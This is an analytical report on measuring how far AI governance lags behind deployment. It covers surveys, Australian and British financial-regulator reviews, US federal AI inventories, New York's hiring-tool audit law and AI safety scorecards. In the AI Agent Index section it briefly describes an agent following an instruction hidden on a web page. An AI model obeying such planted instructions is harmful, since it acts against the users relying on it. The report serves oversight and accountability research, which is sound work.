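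They consider the second kind more common and more consequential. Organizations that cannot tell whether their work achieves its purpose tend to add complexity, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. The surgical checklist may be an example. Biffl and colleagues cite a study of large community hospitals in Ontario. Nearly all of the hospitals reported 99% to 100% compliance, but deaths and complications from surgery did not fall. Either the teams were not actually completing the checklist or completing it did not help, and we can't tell which from the compliance figures.

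Asking about actual work instead of policies can reveal the first kind of decoupling. The second kind is harder for a survey to find, because the respondent can truthfully answer yes to every question about the work. Finding it requires data on results, such as how many faults the reviews caught and how many they missed.

Decoupling can occur without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. They found that among firms under identical pressures, some decoupled intentionally, while others did so through local decisions that nobody coordinated. The developers in *Engaged AI Governance* felt that certain documentation requirements had so little to do with the quality of their product that the benefits beyond compliance were "negligible". A team like that may fill in the forms honestly but without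 thinking about the risks, and its managers may sincerely believe that the process works.

### What respondents cannot know

Even an honest respondent can only report what they know and remember. *Asking for a Friend* (2018), a study of surveys about computer security, lists difficulty in remembering past events among the well-known weaknesses of self-reports. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared 122 people's survey answers with six weeks of their recorded security behavior and found that only a relatively small number of behaviors matched. A technology chief answering for 60 AI systems has a harder task than someone describing their own computer.

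Surveys are most clearly unreliable on unapproved AI use, because staff have a reason to hide it. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an IBM study of 602 organizations that had suffered data breaches. In 2026, 43% had security incidents involving shadow AI (AI used without approval), up from 20% a year earlier. The study also found that 68% had no AI governance policy, whereas 87% of the large organizations in the AAA-ICDR survey had principles or policies. Organizations that have suffered a breach may be less well run than most, and some of the increase in incidents could reflect better detection. Still, these organizations had an incident to investigate, while an executive answering a general survey may never have checked for unapproved use.

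Survey answers can also be unreliable when organizations buy AI from outside vendors. About two-thirds of the organizations in the Australian index used AI systems from vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance. At least 45% therefore used vendors' AI without having checked those claims. If these organizations told a survey that their AI had been tested, many would be relying on the vendor's word.

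Respondents' ignorance mostly makes the gap look smaller, as an incomplete inventory does. But if a respondent does not know about safety work that a colleague has done, and analysts count "don't know" as "no", the gap will look larger. This may have happened with some of the hospital figures.

### Who paid for the survey

A company that sells governance tools benefits if the reported gap is large, while an executive answering for their own company benefits if it is small. A single survey can contain both biases, but they may not cancel out, because one may be larger than the other.

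A survey's sponsor can make the gap look larger without changing any answers. It can ask whether something has ever gone wrong instead of how often, as OneTrust did when it asked about delays to AI projects. It can also compare an easy question with a hard one, or publicize the worst of many results. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defense contractors, commissioned the survey that found contractors' confidence falling. Fifth Quadrant offers help with responsible AI, and its most quoted result compares respondents' confidence in human intervention with a stricter practice than the one they were rating.

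The answers may still be accurate. The best protection is to publish the full questionnaire with every result, so that readers can redo the comparison, as they can with the Australian report. Results that go against a sponsor's interest deserve more weight. Government funding removes the sales motive, though officials may still prefer figures that show their policies working.

### A better survey

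A survey that avoided most of these errors would have six features:

1. **System-level counts.** It asks how many AI systems are in use and how many have received the practice.
2. **A named standard.** It states what counts as an evaluation, including the test, the data and how recent it must be.
3. **Evidence on request.** Respondents agree in advance to show documents for a few systems, which the surveyor picks at random.
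4. **A fixed panel.** The same organizations answer each time, so that a change in the results is not just a change in who responded.
5. **"Don't know" reported.** The results show these answers separately from "no".
6. **Two respondents per organization.** One runs the AI program and the other uses the systems or deals with their failures. They answer separately, and the results show how often they disagree.

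The AHA's question about the share of models evaluated for bias is among the better questions that have been published. It fully has only the fifth of the six features, since hospitals can answer "don't know" and ASTP published how many did. It partly has the first, because it asks about the share of models but not the number, and the fourth, because the AHA invites every hospital each year but a different set responds.

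The question fails on the other three. It gives an example of a bias test, comparing false alarms between groups of patients, but does not require that test or specify how recent it must be. Nobody asks to see the evaluation, and one person answers for the hospital.

A stricter version could read: "How many predictive models did your hospital use in patient care on 1 June? For how many of these did someone compare error rates between patient groups, using your own patients' data, in the previous 12 months? For how many do you not know whether anyone did?" A nurse manager or quality officer would answer the same questions without seeing the chief information officer's answers.

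Checking a small sample of answers would make the survey more useful. Suppose 57% of hospitals report evaluating most of their models, and the surveyor asks a random 100 of those hospitals for proof. If 80 can supply it, the best estimate of the share with proven evaluations is 0.57 × 0.80, or about 46%, with a range of roughly 41% to 50% due to sampling error in the check. The surveyor should also check some hospitals that answered "no" or "don't know", since a few may have evaluated their models without the respondent knowing.

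The surveyor should ask for the measured error rates instead of a completed form, because staff can tick a box without doing the test. Someone from outside the organization should also do the checking. *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* reports 98% compliance with surgical checklists when colleagues audited each other, compared with an average of 75% in a review of other studies. The researchers thought their figure might be too high.

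All this would take respondents more work, and some would drop out. A longer questionnaire that cut the response rate from 51% to 30% would widen the non-response range from 49 points to 70, which could reduce accuracy by more than the better questions improved it. A regulator could avoid the problem by choosing a few hundred organizations at random and requiring them to answer. If 80% answered, the range would narrow to 20 points, even though far fewer organizations took part.

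## What regulators found when they inspected financial firms

In a supervisory review, a regulator chooses the firms and can compel them to hand over records and answer questions. Two Australian regulators have published such reviews on AI, and Britain's FCA has published examples drawn partly from its supervision. Their findings broadly match what firms report in surveys, but also show how little a firm may be doing when it reports "human oversight" or "monitoring".

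### How a review differs from a survey

A survey records a firm's claim that it monitors its models, but a regulator can check the claim by requesting the monitoring reports, looking at the date on the latest one and asking its author what the firm did about the problems. Firms also have more reason to be accurate with a regulator, because misleading one can bring penalties. If a regulator is still unsure, it can call in outsiders. In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets the FCA obtain an independent view of activities that concern it, according to the trade body bulletin NPA's *FCA News and publication alerts* (2026).

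Regulators can also compel firms to respond, which avoids non-response. All 23 Australian firms in ASIC's 2024 review supplied information. But ASIC did not choose the firms at random, so they may not be typical. The review also began with written questions, and much of what ASIC learned came from the firms' descriptions of themselves.

### ASIC's review of 23 firms

ASIC, which regulates how Australian financial firms treat their customers, selected banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers that it thought most likely to be using AI. It asked them to list every AI use that affected consumers, directly or indirectly, as of December 2023, to provide their policies, and to explain how they managed the risks. It examined every use in detail at firms that had few, and a subset at firms that had many. In June 2024 it met 12 of the firms to ask further questions. The review left out back-office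 functions, trading, and models used to comply with laws that other regulators administer.

The firms reported 624 uses. Three firms had more than 100 each, so together they accounted for at least 303, nearly half the total. Nine firms had between one and five, and two had none. The true total was probably higher, because some large firms listed several uses on one line and ASIC usually counted lines.

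About 57% of the AI uses were less than two years old or still in development. Generative AI made up 5% of live uses but 22% of those in development, and 44 of the 48 generative uses either went live in 2023 or were not yet live. These figures somewhat overstate how new firms' AI was, because they leave out older systems that firms had already retired.

ASIC considered most of the uses cautious. AI generally helped staff make decisions or work faster, and few systems dealt with customers directly. ASIC found no firm using unconventional outside data, such as social media activity, to decide on credit or insurance.

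The firms' policies were less reassuring:

- About half of the 23 firms had updated their risk management policies or procedures for AI.
- Twelve had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or related ideas such as bias.
- Ten had any documented rule or principle on telling customers about AI.
- None appeared to have a specific process for customers to challenge what an AI system had done.

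Some firms pointed to their ordinary complaints process, but a customer who doesn't know that AI was involved is unlikely to complain about it.

Firms also tended to consider risks to themselves before risks to customers. Some used identity-checking models developed overseas and sent anyone who failed the check to staff for manual review. These firms had thought about the risk of missing a fraudster, but had not identified the risk that the model would fail some groups of Australians more often because its developers had trained it on a different population.

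Firms did not always apply good new policies to systems already in use. One insurer had introduced a requirement to consider telling customers about AI, but had not applied it to an older model that directly affected people making claims. "It wasn't in our process then; it is now", the firm told ASIC. Such a firm can report having a disclosure policy even if the policy does not cover its oldest systems, which may affect the most customers.

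### How ASIC decided which firms had fallen behind

ASIC made two judgments about each firm. The first was how mature its AI governance was. The least mature firms had not considered AI risks specifically and relied entirely on their existing rules. In the middle were firms that had considered them but left most decisions to individual business units. The most mature had an AI strategy, an accountable executive or committee, regular reports to the board, and policies covering a system from design to retirement. The second judgment concerned the scale and nature of the firm's AI use. Combining the two gave four groups:

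| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited AI use** | 9 firms, broadly aligned | 4 firms, governance ahead |
| **Significant AI use** | 2 firms, governance behind | 8 firms, broadly aligned |

The two firms in the bottom left had started using AI that affected consumers without considering its challenges systematically or changing their governance. They were 9% of the sample, but the sample included firms with so little AI that they could hardly fall behind on this grid. They were 20% of the ten firms with significant AI use. Neither figure is a good estimate for the industry. Even if ASIC had drawn its 23 firms at random, finding two such firms would be consistent with a true share of about 1% to 28%.

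Both lagging firms were relatively small, and neither was using or developing generative AI. Eighteen of the 22 live uses of generative AI were at the eight firms with significant AI use and mature governance. At least in this sample, most of the firms using generative AI were not the ones that worried the regulator most.

Firms that ASIC classed as "broadly aligned" did not necessarily have strong AI governance. Nine of the 17 aligned firms had no specific AI governance and counted as aligned only because they used little AI. If one of them bought a credit model, a fraud detector and a claims assistant without changing its policies, it could move into the lagging group. ASIC judged the eight heavier users' governance as mature relative to the other firms, which leaves open whether it was good enough. ASIC published no scores or cut-offs, so nobody outside it can repeat the classification.

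The firms' plans suggest that more of them could fall behind. Fourteen intended to use more AI, and 13 of those were improving their governance or planning to, but only one appeared to have finished the improvements before the expected increase.

### A credit model the lender could not explain

The case ASIC described in most detail was a firm with ten AI uses. The firm had no AI strategy, no policies on designing, deploying or overseeing AI, and no risk rating for any of the ten uses. One use produced a score predicting whether a customer would default. The score was one input into credit decisions, so it could lead the firm to refuse someone a loan or offer less.

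About ten months after the model went live, an internal report to a senior committee identified several problems with it. The developers had a "limited understanding" of the other company's platform on which they had built it. Critical documentation was missing, and there was no monitoring process. Nobody could explain which variables drove an applicant's score. The report also described the model as stable, although the firm had only a limited ability to check. The firm used the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler, explainable one.

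Customers therefore received an unexplained score for about a year or more. ASIC's review did not test the outcomes of individual systems, so it did not establish whether anyone was wrongly denied a loan because of the score. The firm was planning to expand its use of AI and feared being "left behind" by competitors if it didn't.

The main advantage of a review, as this case shows, is access to internal documents. The clearest evidence was a report the firm had written for its own managers, who needed to know how bad the problem was. A questionnaire would not have obtained the report, and a respondent who had never seen it could have described the firm's controls quite differently.

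ASIC found a similar weakness at another lender, whose supplier recalibrated the scores from its default model. The lender noted that it did not have enough time to test the change thoroughly, and it did not record the effects. At a third firm, weekly monitoring picked up unexpected scores from the same kind of model. Staff traced and fixed the cause, then checked for harm to customers and found none. Of the three firms, all of which used AI to predict default, only the third could have detected a problem quickly.

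### APRA's review of the largest institutions

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), Australia's other main financial regulator, oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds. In late 2025 it examined a group of the largest and described the results in a letter to the whole industry, APRA (2026). All the institutions were adopting AI, and many were trialling or introducing it in work such as processing loan applications, sorting insurance claims and writing software. APRA found weaknesses in five areas.

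Board directors were keen on AI's benefits, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge what managers told them. APRA thought they relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining risks such as unpredictable behaviour.

Most institutions accepted that existing rules applied to AI, but few had turned those rules into working governance. They tended to treat AI as just another technology. APRA found weak controls for monitoring how models behaved after launch, managing changes, and retiring old systems.

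Institutions often checked AI at a single point in time or by sampling, which APRA considered ill suited to models that change over time. Few continuously checked for bias or declining accuracy. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, particularly agents and AI-written code, and their work often lagged behind deployment.

**Security.** Firms had not adapted their access controls to AI agents. The volume and speed of AI-assisted programming strained the checks that software must pass before release. Staff also used AI tools outside approved controls, and institutions often relied on written policy or on catching misuse afterwards, without technical barriers to prevent it.

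Some institutions depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. Few had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would leave or replace a critical provider. Contracts with providers often lacked specific terms on audits, model updates or incident reporting.

These findings are more worrying because they come from the largest institutions, which can best afford specialists. Smaller firms may have the same weaknesses with fewer people to fix them, although they may also have less AI to oversee.

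The letter contains almost no numbers. APRA did not disclose how many institutions it examined, how many AI systems they had, or how many institutions had each weakness. The letter does not define "few", "some" or "many", so "few" might mean one institution in ten or one in three. It includes no anonymous case histories like ASIC's, so readers cannot easily tell whether weak monitoring meant checking a credit model once a quarter or never checking it at all.

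APRA's letter is therefore good evidence that these weaknesses exist at large institutions, but it cannot serve as a baseline for measuring change. If APRA repeated the review in 2027 and again found that "few" institutions monitored continuously, readers could not tell whether the share had doubled or halved.

### Britain's examples of good and poor practice

In October 2026 the FCA instead published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, which according to its *AI in financial services* (2026) came from contact with industry, supervisory work and its AI Lab. The lab includes AI Live Testing, a scheme in which, according to FOW (2026), firms test AI in real conditions with the regulator's support and oversight. The examples therefore mix what supervisors found with what the FCA learned from firms that were working with it to get their AI right. They can show a firm what to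 copy or avoid, but examples alone can't establish how common a practice is.

The FCA's guidance covers the treatment of customers (including vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). It also warns about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). That matches APRA's concern about institutions with a single supplier.

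Two other FCA exercises were narrower. In one, the FCA engaged with around 140 firms during 2025 and reported that firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether their suppliers' AI activities fitted their own approach to risk (MLex, *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, 2026). The other, a multi-firm exercise, examined the use of the most advanced AI models in cyber defence. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA considers being able to understand and act on security weaknesses more important than finding them with AI.

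APRA saw the same difficulty in Australia, where institutions struggled to fix weaknesses as quickly as AI found them. Suppose a bank's security team can fix 40 weaknesses a month, and an AI tool raises the number it finds from 35 to 60. The backlog now grows by 20 a month, but a survey that measured only whether the bank used AI to look for weaknesses would record an improvement.

British lawyers and industry advisers disagreed about how useful the new examples were. An actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, called them a timely reminder that firms need robust safeguards. Rundle (2026), a lawyer at the firm BCLP, argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

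A lack of specific rules may make it hard to measure compliance as well as to comply. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the FCA does not intend to write rules specific to AI and expects firms to manage its risks under existing ones. Such rules can adapt as technology changes, but they rarely specify how often a bank must test a model or what error rate is too high. Without a definite standard, two supervisors could inspect the same bank and disagree about whether it falls short, and nobody could count how many banks do.

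### What firms report and what reviewers find

In surveys, many British firms reported having a policy but no monitoring of live systems. APRA's review found a similar gap at the institutions it examined, which recognized their duties more often than they carried them out. The surveys and reviews cover different firms, countries and years, so the differences between their figures don't measure how much firms exaggerate. ASIC's review gives a better comparison because it checked some firms' own answers against their records and their responses to further questions.

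Human oversight is the clearest example. Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop", but this could mean that a person made each decision with the model's help, that staff saw only exceptions, that people had been involved in training the model, or that someone tested it from time to time. If a fraud model examines 10,000 payments and refers 50 to staff, the firm can truthfully report a human in the loop even though nobody looks at the other 9,950. British firms' reports of human sign-off could conceal similar differences.

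Firms also meant different things by monitoring. Most of the Australian firms monitored their models, but a few that were new to AI tested them only around launch and reviewed them later only if a problem arose. Many others checked outputs mainly against business measures. A lender that does this might confirm that defaults match its forecast without noticing that it has begun to reject more creditworthy applicants from one group. Some of the firms that report monitoring in surveys probably have no way to detect harm to customers.

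Further questions sometimes made firms look better. Very few mentioned algorithmic bias when first describing the risks of particular systems, but when ASIC asked about it directly, more showed that they had considered and reduced the risk. One firm said it did not test for bias at all. A reviewer who could not ask follow-up questions would have underestimated the firms' work.

Some firms needed extra time to list their AI uses when ASIC requested information, and ASIC suspected that they had no inventory or had scattered their records across several registers. One firm required staff to enter every model in a central register, but discovered while answering ASIC that some were missing. If the firm had been surveyed a month earlier, a respondent could have honestly reported that the register was complete.

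### How much weight reviews deserve

For these reasons, a finding from a review deserves more weight than the same finding from a questionnaire, at least for the firms the regulator examined. It is much weaker evidence about other firms. ASIC chose firms likely to use AI and APRA chose large ones, so the firms in both samples probably use more AI than the industry average. It is harder to say whether their governance is better or worse than average, because firms that use a lot of AI have had more reason to build controls but also have more systems to keep up with.

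Neither regulator reported testing the AI itself, so both could have missed unfair treatment of customers at a firm with good paperwork. The credit model's flaws were visible in a report because someone at the firm had looked for them, and a firm that had never looked would have had no such report to give the regulator.

Regulators also publish reviews to change how firms behave, which gives them a reason to emphasize problems. ASIC called its report *Beware the gap*, although it classified governance as having fallen behind at two of the 23 firms. The title refers partly to what ASIC expected to happen as AI use grew. Regulators may also have a reason to play problems down, since serious failings at the firms they supervise could reflect badly on their own work. If regulators published results for each firm, even without names, readers could better judge whether the reviews overstate or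 understate problems, but neither ASIC nor APRA did.

ASIC came close to being able to measure the lag. It published deployment years for 433 of the live uses: 211 had gone live by the end of 2021, another 86 did so in 2022 and 136 in 2023. If firms had reviewed half of the 433 to some stated standard by the end of 2023, the lag would have been about 23 months, because the number in use passed that level in January 2022. If they had reviewed 80%, the lag would have been just under eight months. The real lags would have been somewhat longer, because the figures omit systems that firms had since retired and so understate earlier AI use.

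ASIC did not publish the number of uses that firms had reviewed, so it is unclear which of these figures is closer to the truth. A regulator that already asks firms to list their AI systems and launch dates could find out by also asking when someone last checked each system.

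## Audits and outside checks of public bodies, employers and AI developers

To measure how far an organization's checks lag behind its AI deployment, outsiders need a list of its AI systems and a record of which ones have been checked. US federal agencies must report much of this information. New York City requires employers to post audits of their hiring tools, and researchers grade AI developers on what they publish. In all three settings, outsiders who find no record of a check often can't tell whether one was done.

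### What federal agencies report

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects a yearly inventory of federal AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133 for 2024, which would make the increase 69%. The lower 2024 figure probably comes from an early version of that year's inventory. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that several agencies, including the Departments of Transportation and Education, were missing from the consolidated list and expected OMB to add them in 2025.

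Part of the growth also reflects better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop that agencies were probably both using more AI and reporting it better, and she also pointed to NASA. NASA listed 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260%, which implies that it listed about 18 the year before. It accounts for 22% of the overall increase from 1,757.

Most of the 3,611 uses were pilots or not yet deployed, so the total overstates agencies' live use of AI. It can also understate that use, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) now lets agencies report some common commercial tools together. A chatbot that thousands of staff use may not appear as a separate entry.

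The inventory also has fields for safeguards. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memo, requires agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, a label VA did not give its clinical chat tools. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial compilation, lists 445 high-impact uses, 12% of the total. These uses require testing, an assessment of their effects on people's rights, an independent review, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. About seven in ten agencies gave no information on each of these safeguards.

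A blank field may mean the agency skipped the work, did it without recording it, or did not have to do it yet. The memo gave agencies a year to adopt the practices, and they compiled the 2025 inventory before that deadline. AI Analytics therefore records blanks as "not stated". The 70% figure also counts agencies rather than systems, so the share of systems without a reported safeguard could be much higher or lower.

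AI Analytics also gives a figure of 16 for appeals, but it is unclear whether these are systems or agencies. If they are systems, fewer than 4% of the high-impact uses have an appeal process. If they are agencies, 39% of the 41 agencies on the site have at least one.

All these shares depend on which systems agencies choose to call high-impact, and FedScoop found substantial variation between agencies. The Netherlands Court of Audit's concern about Dutch bodies rating their own systems as low risk applies here too, because agencies don't have to apply the five safeguards to uses they don't label high-impact.

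A firmer number for 2024 comes from BABL AI, which audits AI systems. It reports that OMB gave agencies an extra year to apply the required practices to 206 uses, about a tenth of the inventory. Agencies said they had difficulty arranging independent evaluations, reducing emerging risks and completing impact assessments. The count includes only uses for which agencies requested more time and OMB agreed, so probably at least 206 lacked a required practice. OMB also requires agencies to report waivers, which excuse a system from a requirement, but there appears to be no published total for 2025.

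### What government auditors add

Audits can identify agencies that have failed to publish a required AI inventory. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024 despite a legal duty to do so. SBA published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses. Before then, totals compiled from published inventories would have included no SBA uses, whether or not the agency used AI. SBA officials told GAO that they could not determine why the earlier inventories were not published, because documentation was lacking and the responsible staff had changed.

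Some audits rely on agencies' lists of AI uses without verifying each entry. In July 2025 GAO reported, based on inventories that 11 agencies had sent to OMB, that their AI uses had grown from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their generative AI uses from 32 to 282. GAO had selected agencies that reported using generative AI, so the roughly ninefold increase in generative AI uses may exceed the growth across the whole government.

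The inspectors at USDA compared each listed system with a specific rule, so they could report coverage, which auditors cannot do if they check only whether an inventory exists.

GAO also cannot force an agency to change. After an earlier audit of federal AI inventories, OMB disagreed with one of GAO's recommendations because it had recently taken action, and another agency rejected the recommendation addressed to it. GAO maintained that its recommendations were warranted.

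New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, criticized New York City in 2026 for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State New York (2026). The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That increase could reflect better reporting, but it could also reflect agencies buying tools faster than the city can check them.

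### New York City's law on hiring tools

DiNapoli's office has also examined how the city enforces Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial AI, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion, such as software that scans résumés or scores applicants, must have an independent auditor test it every year. It must also post the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

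The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply. The audit covers only race and sex, so it would not reveal that a tool was rejecting older or disabled applicants.

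Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For the later *Null Compliance* study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits at 18 (4.6%) and notices at 13 (3.3%). The journalism professor Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, a human resources association, that the law was "absolutely toothless".

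The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used AI in hiring, and others may have stopped. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers retreating from the tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their tool. SHRM notes that legislators narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. The law now applies only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers make that judgment themselves.

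For example, two companies might use the same software to score résumés. The first interviews the 50 people with the highest scores, accepts that the law applies and posts an audit. The second tells its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, decides that the law does not apply and posts nothing. If its recruiters never look below the top 50, the second company is probably breaking the law, but its website looks the same as one from a company that doesn't use AI.

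Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers had to post an audit, which nobody outside them knows:

| Employers that had to post an audit | Share that did |
|---|---|
| All 391 | 5% |
| 200 | 9% |
| 50 | 36% |
| Only the 18 that posted | 100% |

The posted audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them could explain this. A company whose tool scores 0.6 has a strong reason to conclude that it is not covered, since publishing the result could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

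The city could resolve much of this uncertainty by requesting records, but its enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had handled complaints poorly and reviewed companies inaccurately. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department had done little to look for violations on its own.

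The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The difference shows that an official count of violations can be low because officials missed some. It does not show that half of the companies broke the law, since several of the 17 may be at one company and the law may not have applied in every case. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations.

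Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, but an employer that the city never checks pays nothing. A more useful rule would require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and to give the reason for any exemption it claims. Researchers could then distinguish employers without AI from those that had exempted themselves, and the city could decide which employers to check first.

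### Grading AI developers on what they disclose

Researchers who assess AI developers mostly work from public documents. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known scorecard. For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance and information sharing. The areas contain 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether staff can safely report concerns.

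The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. The next table compares the overall scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). A score of 4 is an A, 2 is a C and 0 is an F.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
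| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Companies with good safety practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score because it gives the graders more evidence and because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered in earlier editions but not in 2026, and its score fell by 0.52. Some of that fall may be due to not answering rather than to any change in how it tests its models.

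Smaller changes in grade mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. The 2026 edition also had two new indicators and a new panel member. Outsiders cannot recalculate the results, because the experts could weight the indicators in each area as they saw fit and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection has some merit for controls that customers can add, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

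A score based on documents can be too low or too high. The institute says it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A company that spent heavily on this would therefore gain nothing in the index. The institute also cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true, so a company could earn credit for a detailed testing procedure that its engineers skip when a launch is late.

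Some of the index's evidence avoids this weakness. Its section on current harms includes results from outside safety tests of the models. Documents are also good evidence of what a company has promised. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new policies.

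Participation has increased since mid-2025, when three of seven companies answered the survey (Future of Life Institute, *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement*, 2025). The AI Agent Index, which covers individual products instead of companies, had a lower response rate. Its researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries on their agents, but only 23% replied, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

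The AI Agent Index, led by the University of Cambridge, has 45 fields of information for each of 30 widely deployed agents. The researchers used an AI model to screen the entries for errors, and people reviewed its suggestions. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), and these gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the index lists no third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a "system card", a document on design and safety, that covered the agent itself.

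A developer may publish a safety report on the language model inside an agent but none on the agent itself, which can do things the model alone cannot. A model might reliably refuse a user's request to write a fraudulent email, but follow an instruction hidden on a web page once it controls a browser. A hospital or bank that relied on the model's safety report would learn little about that risk. The developer may have tested for it privately, but a customer deciding whether to buy the agent cannot assume it did.

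Of the 1,000 companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data, 48% disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Fowler reports that 76% of those companies reported oversight by management, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. Multiplying 48% by 41% suggests that about 20% of all the companies disclosed both an AI strategy or guidelines and a policy shared with staff. The share that have both could be higher, since companies have little reason to tell investors how they share AI policies with employees.

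Fowler also writes that 97% of companies "failed to consider" the environmental impact of their AI when deciding whether to deploy it. But the data come from disclosures, so they show only that these companies did not report considering it. Similarly, the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing a material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but companies could have added this disclosure to their annual reports without changing how they use AI.

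### The auditors that AI companies have promised

Auditors with inside access could replace some of this guesswork. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the work. The accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

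On 3 December, the White House announced dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to:

- form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026
- have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027
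- try to convene an independent committee of its board by the same date, to check whether it is keeping to the accord.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies must hire them a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts in early January may have no agreed standard to apply.

The next table compares these auditors with the other outside checks.

| Check | Access | Independence | Standard | Consequence |
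|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government audit | Agency records and staff | Separate from the agency | Laws and official rules | Recommendations that the agency may reject |
| New York bias audit | Data on whom the tool selects | Employer hires the auditor | A set calculation with no pass mark | Publication, and fines if the city finds a violation |
| AI Safety Index and AI Agent Index | Mostly public documents and companies' replies | Separate from the companies | Researchers' own criteria | Publicity |
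| Auditors under the accord | Internal controls, to an extent not yet clear | Company hires the auditor | Companies' internal standards, due in January | Reports to the company's board |

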